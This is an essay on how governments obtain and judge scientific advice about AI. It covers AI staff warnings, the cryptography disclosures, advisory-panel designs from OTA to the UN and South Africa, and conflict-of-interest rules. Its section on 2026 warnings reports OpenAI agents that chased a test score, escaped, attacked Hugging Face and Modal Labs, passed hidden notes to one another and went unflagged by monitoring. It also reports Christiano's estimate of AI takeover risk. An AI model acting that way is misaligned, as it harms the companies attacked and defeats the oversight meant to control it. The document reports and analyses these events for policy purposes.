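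These cases also show that a warning can succeed without being accurate. Frisch and Peierls underestimated how much uranium-235 a bare sphere needs to explode, which is about 50 kilograms, by a factor of nearly a hundred, though they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. The German project that frightened Szilard never came close to building one. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, but offered the excuse that the Germans might have succeeded.

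### Warnings from inside the AI companies

In 2026 many of the most prominent warnings about AI came from people who build it. They followed an accident in which OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents had been trying to improve their score on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* adds that the attack lasted four days and also hit a second company, Modal Labs.

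Worse details came out over the next two months. Gioino (2026) recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months, that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published an outside investigation. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, and in September OpenAI reported another escape.

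OpenAI made no demand in its July disclosure, but the attack shook people who had not been easily frightened. Sam Altman, its chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI development, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI temporarily paused its own training.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted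 society to be able to slow development later, but as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* points out, they did not call for a pause.

A chief executive might ask a government to help him slow down because the companies face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather go slowly together than race. If one slows, the other can take the lead by racing, and if one races, the other has to race to avoid falling behind, so both race. An agreement can solve this if each side can check that the other is keeping it, but nobody yet has a reliable way to check. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, still wanted the laboratories to start designing methods for doing so before the government got involved.

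Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. Yet Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, still found it unclear how the industry and the US government could proceed. Like Szilard in 1939, the signatories had started with a modest request, but theirs was aimed at restraint, as the Franck Report was. By September they had clearer agreement from their employers than from the government they had addressed.

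Paul Christiano went further in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human ratings and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He said there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He admitted that no model or set of past cases supports such a number and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

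His argument relied partly on the Hugging Face attack. He thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake when it matters most. He also asks for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. A lecturer can say this more frankly than a thousand signatories could, but officials have no duty to reply.

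### The case against pacing

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take the employees' letter seriously but are not persuaded that pacing would do more good than harm. They work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation. They accept that AI is taking over more AI research, but find it less clear how much this will speed up progress or create severe risks. They also worry that a new government regulator might concentrate power in a few companies, and that poorly designed rules could put the more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.

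Martin describes a fatalistic belief in the industry that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. On this view, an indefinite pause cannot work, and a slowdown can only buy time. A slowdown would also be expensive. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, so a slowdown would affect people far outside the industry. They would also wait longer for any benefits from the delayed models.

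But Fist and colleagues do not advise governments to wait. They want thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They also want more disclosure, and technology that would let countries that distrust each other verify an agreement. These proposals are close to what the employees asked for. The doubts Fist and colleagues raise count more against Christiano's request to slow down now, which depends on accepting something like his estimate of the risk. Disclosure is a good place to start, since the companies still hold much of the evidence.

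### The cryptography findings

The discoveries that became public in December 2026 tested whether companies could warn people without giving attackers a method. Encryption uses mathematics to scramble information so that only the intended reader can recover it, and it protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately warning the US government since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

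The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked AI companies to pause AI cryptography research. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that small, defined teams could continue if they coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company complied.

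The public learned of this in a confusing order. In late November rumours spread that the laboratories had broken encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published a new attack on the mathematics behind two "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers had designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack was theoretical and, at the key sizes in use, slower than existing methods. Many people concluded that the alarm was exaggerated. Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use, and urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agency did not name the companies or the systems. A separate government statement said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

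Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timing. They promised to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 and to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks. They did not mention a request to pause, but they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this argument as apparent confirmation that their tests were continuing.

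They took that argument from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. She wants companies to be careful about disclosing discoveries but not to slow discovery itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If the experts stop trying, the weaknesses remain, and no one can assume that only a few American laboratories will find them. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument can be judged without trusting her motives.

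Goldwasser's argument is strong in this case because a repair exists. Defenders who learn of a weakness can start moving to the new standards without knowing the details. A regional hospital authority, for example, can list the systems that use older encryption, upgrade those it can and isolate the rest until they can be upgraded. The argument is weaker on theft. A thief who copied the method before hospitals had upgraded could use it against them, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. No upgrade will protect data they already have. The NSA's request for small teams addresses theft without ending the research, so the two positions are closer than they look. Goldwasser's argument is also hard to apply to pacing AI as a whole, because nobody has a tested replacement ready for safety techniques that fail.

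Withholding information can also do harm, because people draw conclusions from silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. In 2026 rumours filled the gaps in what had been disclosed. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi quotes a critic who blamed Anthropic for causing "unnecessary panic" by keeping a harmless result secret for weeks. thezvi replies that people were wrong to infer from one harmless result that nothing else was going on. Both have a point. The companies were right to withhold the method, but an earlier official statement about the existence of a problem, its urgency and what to do about it would have left less room for rumour.

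### The costs of raising an alarm

Even careful scientists raise many false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose a group looks into 1,000 possible dangers, of which 50 are real, and warns about 90% of the real ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It gives 45 true warnings and 95 false ones, so about two in three of its warnings are false, even though it judged 90% of the cases correctly. A government that stopped listening after two false alarms would lose a good source of warnings.

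Warnings that aren't borne out still damage credibility. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since brought this up when companies call their own models dangerous. Scientists can limit the damage by giving probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended, and saying in advance what would change their minds. A government can then check whether things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten.

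Conflicts of interest make warnings even less reliable. If the same group gained from warnings and so warned about 30% of the harmless cases, only 45 of its 330 alarms would be true, or about one in seven. AI companies may gain from warnings, since a warning about a model also advertises its power, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. They also have reasons to play dangers down. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. AI shares fell after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. A minister therefore cannot tell from a company's interests alone whether it is exaggerating, and needs someone independent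 to check. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, did this for the cryptography findings when he said publicly that there was a new discovery and that it was "valid".

Employees who warn may also lose their jobs, and that threat discourages true warnings as well as frivolous ones. If fear cut the group's true alarms from 45 to 25 and its false ones from 95 to 19, more than half of its alarms would be true, but half the real dangers would go unreported. In an earlier letter, covered in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from taking their concerns outside their companies. California has since passed a law protecting some whistleblowers at AI companies.

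In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he said the company told him, without details or anything in writing, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. In their letter the three said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking up.

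Scripps News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. A company that holds dangerous findings needs rules about who may share them, as the cryptography case shows, and an employee can raise a valid concern and still break such a rule. Most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, thezvi notes, though few of those outsiders could have known what the investigation found.

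No one can check either account without OpenAI's evidence. The researchers addressed their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, on which Christiano now sits. The committee could examine the evidence in confidence and report whether it supports the dismissals. Without such a finding, OpenAI's remaining researchers have to guess how much they can tell an outside evaluator without being fired.

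## Choosing the advisory body, its members and its safeguards

To check a warning about an AI system, a minister needs advisers who know the field and can't be rewarded or punished by the company that built the system. A government setting up an advisory body has to decide whether it will be permanent, how close it will be to ministers, who picks its subjects, how its members will handle disagreement, who appoints them, who funds the work and who may change the text of its advice.

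### The design choices

A temporary panel suits a question that can be settled. Busy scientists are more willing to join because the work takes months rather than years, and the panel cannot turn into an office that writes reports to justify its budget. But once it dissolves, nobody is left to update its advice when the evidence changes. The United Nations has used both forms. Its temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI started work in 2023, proposed a standing scientific panel, and dissolved after publishing its final report in 2024. A standing body seems better for frontier AI because a report may be out of date within months. If officials keep calling the former members of a temporary panel, the government probably dissolved it too soon. A standing body is in trouble if it publishes reports on schedule but nobody asks about them.

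Advisers inside government see confidential papers and hear of decisions while ministers can still change them, but they depend on those ministers' goodwill. In October 2009 the UK home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, the pharmacologist who chaired the government's advisory council on drugs, after Nutt argued in public that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Several other members resigned in protest. Inside advisers' advice deserves suspicion if they never disagree with government policy. Outside advisers can publish what they like, but they often learn of a decision after the minister has made it. Their advice is failing if they keep discussing choices that ministers have already made.

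When an advisory body answers questions, at least the person who asked will be interested in the answer, but ministers can avoid an awkward subject by not asking about it. Advisers who set their own agenda can take up such subjects, though they may drift towards whatever interests them as researchers. A government can combine the two approaches by reserving a fixed share of the work, perhaps a fifth, for subjects the advisers choose. If they have chosen none after two years, someone should find out why.

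A unanimous report is hard for a minister to ignore, but members may reach agreement by making the wording vague. Recording dissent shows where they disagreed, though politicians may then quote whichever side suits them. In 1984, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing scientists to experiment on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and printed three formal dissents at the back of its report. Parliament still made the 14-day limit law in 1990. Under the rules for the International AI Safety Report, described in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, writers should also acknowledge where and why experts disagree. If members are likely to contradict a unanimous report in the newspapers, the panel should record their disagreement in the report itself.

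A leader who picks the advisers personally, as California's governor did for a panel on frontier AI, will probably trust them, but the leader's opponents may not. Sharing the appointments between parties, or asking academies for nominations, takes longer but makes it harder to pack the body with allies. A leader can also pack the body with a rule that looks neutral. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. The rule removed university researchers but not scientists employed by the industries the agency regulates. A federal court struck it down in 2020.

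Advisers need protection from their funders, who can withdraw the money. A public budget fixed for several years protects them best, provided the government sets it before they start on anything controversial. Private donors can provide money faster and may be the only source in a poor region, but readers of the advice will wonder what the donors expected in return. A budget cut soon after an unwelcome report is an obvious sign of pressure, but it is harder to notice when advisers have stopped proposing certain subjects.

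Officials who read a draft before publication can correct mistakes and remove secrets, but they can also change the findings. In 2005 The New York Times revealed that Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil-industry lobbyist, had edited government reports on climate change to make the science sound more doubtful. Cooney was a lawyer with no scientific training. A government can guard against this by having officials comment in writing, leaving every decision on the text to the advisers, and publishing the comments and the replies.

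### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress made most of these choices with unusual care when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Members of Congress were tired of relying on the president's experts in disputes such as the one over supersonic airliners. They wanted their own source of technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to inform a legislature or government.

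A board of twelve members of Congress governed OTA, with six from each party and six from each chamber. The chair alternated between the Senate and the House. Despite this balance, board members placed their own aides on OTA's payroll in the early years, and Republicans complained that Edward Kennedy, the Democratic senator who chaired the board, ran the office as his own. OTA's reputation recovered under John Gibbons, a physicist who directed it from 1979 to 1993 and took great care to keep both parties satisfied.

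Most studies began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could ask on behalf of the whole committee or its senior minority member. OTA's staff wrote a proposal setting out the scope and cost, and the board voted on whether to go ahead. A small team then recruited an advisory panel of experts and people who stood to gain or lose from the technology. The panel criticised the work but could not veto it and did not have to endorse the result. The team also commissioned papers, held workshops and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The board then voted on whether to release the report, but did not rewrite its conclusions. OTA usually set out several options with the arguments for each and left the recommendation to Congress, which made it an honest broker in Pielke's sense.

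OTA's study of the human genome project shows how this worked for a new technology. In 1986 biologists were arguing about whether to map and sequence all human DNA, which many feared would take money from better research. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy both had an interest in leading the project. A House committee asked OTA for help, and a team under the physician Robert Cook-Deegan published *Mapping Our Genes* in April 1988. The team found that Congress faced several separate projects, such as maps, sequencing machines and databases, which it could fund at different speeds. The team also compared ways of organising them, including a single lead agency, a task force of several agencies and a consortium with industry. Two months earlier a committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the US national academies, had instead made firm recommendations,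 including $200 million a year and a single lead agency. Congress funded the work, but no single agency was put in charge, and that autumn the two agencies signed an agreement to coordinate it. A legislator who had read only the research council's report would have known what a group of eminent scientists wanted, but much less about the alternative that the government adopted.

OTA published about 750 reports and papers. In its last years it had about 200 staff and an annual budget of around $22 million, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers after promising to shrink the government, and they began with Congress's own budget. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, led an attempt to save the office. The House voted to keep a smaller version, but the Senate refused, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Congress stopped funding the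 office but never repealed the 1972 law.

People who have studied the closure disagree about the reason. The simplest explanation is that the new majority wanted to cut its own costs before it cut anyone else's. Others think conservatives wanted revenge for a paper OTA published in 1984. In it, the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, concluded that a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. President Ronald Reagan's administration was promoting such a shield. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and Gibbons refused after outside experts had reviewed it. A third explanation is that OTA was too slow. Its studies often took well over a year, so some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. Newt Gingrich, the new speaker of the House, thought members could get advice faster by talking to scientists themselves.

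Congress probably wanted to save money, and chose to close OTA because few members had a strong reason to defend it. Congress also cut the budget of its much larger audit office by about a quarter, which fits a drive to save money. Revenge is a weaker explanation, because OTA had survived the years before 1987, when Republicans controlled the Senate and Reagan was president. But the wish to save money doesn't explain why Congress closed OTA and kept the audit office. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), describes neutrality as OTA's strategy for surviving among rival parties and committees. Neutrality earned it respect from many members, but gave few of them a strong reason to fight for it. OTA also worked mainly for committee chairs, who in the House had been Democrats for forty years, and most of the 73 new Republican members there had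 never used it. An advisory body can reduce the risk of being closed by answering short questions from ordinary members as well as writing long studies for chairs.

OTA's pace would be a bigger problem for frontier AI than it was for genetics. At the rate METR measured, the time horizon of AI models would grow 64-fold during a two-year study. OTA's bipartisan board is easier to recommend, because a regional parliament could copy it at little cost, even with only three staff and six-week deadlines.

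### The European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, first relied on one person for scientific advice. Anne Glover, a Scottish biologist, became chief scientific adviser to its president in 2012 and advised him confidentially. In 2014 a group of environmental organisations asked the incoming president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to scrap the post. They disliked Glover's support for genetically modified crops and argued that the post gave one person too much influence in private. The post ended that year, and in 2015 the Commission replaced it with the Scientific Advice Mechanism, which divides the work among three groups and publishes the results.

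In 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the European Commission, asked the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors how the EU could speed up the responsible use of AI in scientific research. The group consists of seven senior scientists whom the Commission appoints. They settled the exact question in a scoping paper. SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, then brought together specialists from several countries, who reviewed the research and wrote an evidence report. The advisers used that report to write a shorter opinion with recommendations. A secretariat of Commission officials organised the meetings and kept the advisers and specialists in contact.

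The Commission received both documents in April 2024. The advisers' main proposal was a European institute, spread over several sites, that would give researchers computing power and data they could not get from companies on acceptable terms. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot with a similar purpose.

Dividing the work this way lets the Commission's advisers make recommendations, which OTA avoided, and publish the evidence separately. Readers can compare the two documents and see where the advisers went beyond the research. The weakness is that the Commission chooses the question. Vestager asked how to speed up the use of AI in science, so the view that it should slow down fell outside her question. The Commission also pays for SAPEA's work, appoints the advisers and employs the secretariat. Publishing everything makes interference easier to spot, but it does not help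 when nobody in the Commission wants to raise a question.

### The United Nations panel and the climate panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can choose more of its own questions. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025, the panel has to write one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It may add shorter briefs on subjects it considers necessary. Its mandate excludes military AI. No more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot join.

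The secretary-general, António Guterres, opened a call for candidates on 25 September 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the next five weeks, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments could nominate candidates, and the selectors considered those nominations along with expertise, region and gender. Guterres then sent the General Assembly 40 names for 40 seats, so governments could only accept or reject his choices. They accepted by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the panel itself, saying that "AI governance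 is not a matter for the UN to dictate", Euronews (2026) reported.

The members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. They elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Most members are academics, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists one employee each from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and a managing director of the Russian bank Sberbank.

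Governments had argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone agreed that large technology companies should not influence the panel, though Oweke doubts that this is possible with four of their employees on it. Governments eventually adopted a vague text that left the panel to write its own rules on evidence, drafting and disagreement.

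They also did not settle who would pay for the panel. They asked the UN, which was short of cash, to support it within existing resources. According to the UN's transcript, a South African journalist asked Guterres how an organisation with no money would manage that, and he replied that he was sure funding could be found. The money came from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund. The founding resolution also invites companies to contribute, as long as the contributions are public, so an AI developer could help pay for the panel's assessment of its own products.

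The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It warned that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It also listed questions it could not yet answer confidently, including AI's effect on jobs and on the economy as a whole. The report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point.

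A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel was asking for trust it had not yet earned. The panel's report names the donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions attached, and it contains no declarations of the members' interests. The panel has a mandate to document disagreement, but readers cannot tell who disagreed about what. They also cannot tell why the panel gave more space to catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems. The researchers did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and said that these gaps were no evidence that donors or companies had captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the temporary UN body that proposed the panel.

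Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments could filter the panel's conclusions, as they can in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC scientists write long assessments and a short Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates then have to reach consensus on each sentence of the summary. The scientists attend these meetings and can refuse a change that contradicts the full assessment.

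In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed several charts from the summary on cutting emissions. The charts grouped countries by income, and some governments feared that others would use these groupings against them in treaty negotiations. The charts remained in the full report, which governments accept without editing each line, but far fewer people read it. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international agreements, complained that many delegates had a conflict of interest because they also negotiated the treaties.

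A government that has approved a summary line by line can hardly dismiss it afterwards, but this kind of approval takes time. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, whereas the UN's AI panel reported within four months of its first meeting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the wording by a two-thirds vote on each change. No single country could have blocked a sentence, but the council could still have overruled the scientists on a matter of fact. AI changes so quickly that the UN was right to leave the text to the panel and accept weaker commitment from governments.

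The UN had already addressed the Umeå researchers' question about editing in its FAQ, written before the report came out, which states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". According to the report's closing pages, the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on matters of substance, though UN officials coordinated the rest of the secretariat. Governments still have a different kind of influence, because members who want the panel to survive have a reason to avoid offending the countries that may vote on its future. The *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives May 2027 as the date for presenting its next annual report, and the General Assembly may decide on the panel's future at a review that begins later that year.

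The criticism about conflicts of interest has held up better. An early draft of the resolution, which the United Nations (2025) circulated that June, only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts. The final version requires them to do so when they apply and for as long as they serve, but it doesn't require the UN to publish what they disclose. In September 2026 the newspaper Byline Times investigated the panel's ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This acknowledgment doesn't show that money changed any finding. But the panel would have lost less credibility if it had published the declarations in March, before a newspaper raised the subject.

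### South Africa's panel and the invented references

South Africa set up its panel after withdrawing a draft national AI policy. The government published the draft on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. The draft proposed an AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, among other things. Later that month the news outlet News24 found that several of the draft's academic sources did not exist, as ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) recounts. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, confirmed the finding and announced on 26 April that he was withdrawing the draft. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure was more than a technical issue because it had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy".

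Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. One official could have opened a hundred references in about a day, at five minutes each. CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* reports that Malatsi promised consequences for the people responsible. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy. The formal notice appeared on 12 June, two days after the comment period would have closed, and anyone who had spent those weeks preparing a detailed response had to start again.

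The government then appointed an independent panel of AI researchers, lawyers and governance specialists to advise on a new draft. Its chair, Benjamin Rosman, directs an AI institute at the University of the Witwatersrand. According to Head Topics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*, the panel is not responsible for the final policy, and the government may ignore its advice. In return, members may disagree in public and criticise anything they saw during the process. They attend a few formal meetings, hold individual sessions with the officials who write the policy, and comment in writing on the main points of agreement and disagreement.

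This is nearly the opposite of the UN's arrangement. The UN panel controls its own text and publishes it as a broad consensus, whereas members of Rosman's panel don't control the policy's text but can say openly what they think of it. Their freedom to criticise gives the minister a reason to listen, because a member who resigns or complains will make news. That freedom is most useful while the draft can still change. Shortly before the drafting team was due to send its new version to Malatsi, Rosman had not yet seen how the team would combine the panel's ideas, although the panel expected one last round of comments. If the final policy leaves out an important warning, members can say so, but voters will have to decide which account to believe. A written explanation from the minister would make that easier.

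The panel seems to have influenced the redraft. The withdrawn version proposed seven new institutions, which the department came to regard as impractical, and the panel's discussions turned to giving existing bodies new functions and creating a new one only where none of them fits. The panel was less help on jobs. Rosman expects AI to eliminate a great many, but said there was too little evidence to deal with the subject fully in the policy. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi promised in September that the new draft would be ready by March 2027. Officials have repeatedly told panel members to use AI responsibly, and Rosman's rule is that people may use any tool they like if they are willing to take responsibility for the result.

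### A checklist for conflicts of interest

The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for the study panels of a worldwide network of academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be". Conflicts of interest and bias need different treatment. If a scientist has argued for years that AI is dangerous, a government can balance that opinion by appointing someone who disagrees. But adding a member with the opposite opinion does not remove the problem when a scientist would lose money if a regulator restricted a model.

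Advisory bodies differ in whether they make their experts' declarations of interests public. Tucker and colleagues found that the European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The EU's scientific panel on AI, for which the Commission had recruited 60 experts by June 2026, follows the more open model. Each expert must publish a declaration, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

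Disclosing a conflict of interest, without any further safeguard, can make advice more biased. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more if the volunteers guessed accurately, and about $20 when they earned more if the volunteers guessed high. When they also had to disclose the incentive for high guesses, they suggested about $24. The volunteers made some allowance for the bias, but not enough. Perhaps the advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Guessing at coins for small sums differs greatly from serving on a scientific panel, where reputations are at stake, but the result is a good reason to attach a consequence to each declaration.

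The usual conflict-of-interest questions about jobs and shares don't cover two ties that are important in AI. Many university researchers depend on companies for computing power or early access to models, and many former employees of AI companies have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise in writing not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A panel member bound by such a promise could withhold the most relevant information they have.

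| Interest | What each member declares | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Jobs and paid advice over the last three years, current job offers, and the same for a partner | Employees of an AI developer give evidence as witnesses but do not draft or vote on findings about its products |
| Shares | Shares, options and stakes in investment funds that hold AI companies, including those of the household | The member sells them or, if the company is private and a sale is impossible, leaves the room for decisions that could affect their value |
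| Research funding | Grants, gifts and sponsored posts, with the amounts, the share of the laboratory's budget and any AI investments of the donor | The member does not lead work on a question in which the funder has a stake. Public grants go on the form too, but do not disqualify anyone |
| Computing access | Free computing credits and early or special access to models, with their market value, and whether the company may see results before publication | A member whose own research would stop if the company withdrew access does not assess that company's models |
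| Confidentiality agreements | The other party, the subjects, the end date and any ban on criticism | The company waives the agreement for the panel's work, or the member stays out of the subjects it covers |

Someone other than the chair should check the answers, ideally a small committee that includes a lawyer and nobody from the panel. Members should update their answers before each new subject, since they may receive a grant or a job offer halfway through a study. It can still be legitimate for the advisory body to impose secrecy. Members of the EU panel have to protect the confidential information they receive, and a region that wants to see a developer's test results will probably have to promise the same protection. Members should owe this duty to the public body, which can then decide what to release.

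Strict conflict-of-interest rules are harder to apply in a region with few AI researchers. Suppose a province appoints eight experts, then learns that five of them run their research on free computing credits from the company that wants to sell the province an AI tutor. Only the other three could assess the tutor. If the province sends out the checklist before it appoints anyone, it can still invite experts from elsewhere.

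## Judging incomplete evidence and forecasting

A province that has found independent experts to assess an AI tutor also needs evidence for them to assess. They may have the supplier's test results, a survey of teachers who enjoyed using the tutor, and a trial that another country ran with last year's version. None of these shows whether the tutor will help the province's pupils next year. Panels on AI rarely get better evidence, and a minister who has to sign a contract in the spring cannot wait for it.

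### From findings to advice

The panel can begin by asking who produced each source and whether its design could have shown the claim to be false. These are separate questions, because companies and universities can both produce careful trials or useless surveys. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding up their work while it slowed them down by 19%. A survey alone would have missed the slowdown. The models in that study are long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current ones, but teachers could misjudge an AI tutor in the same way.

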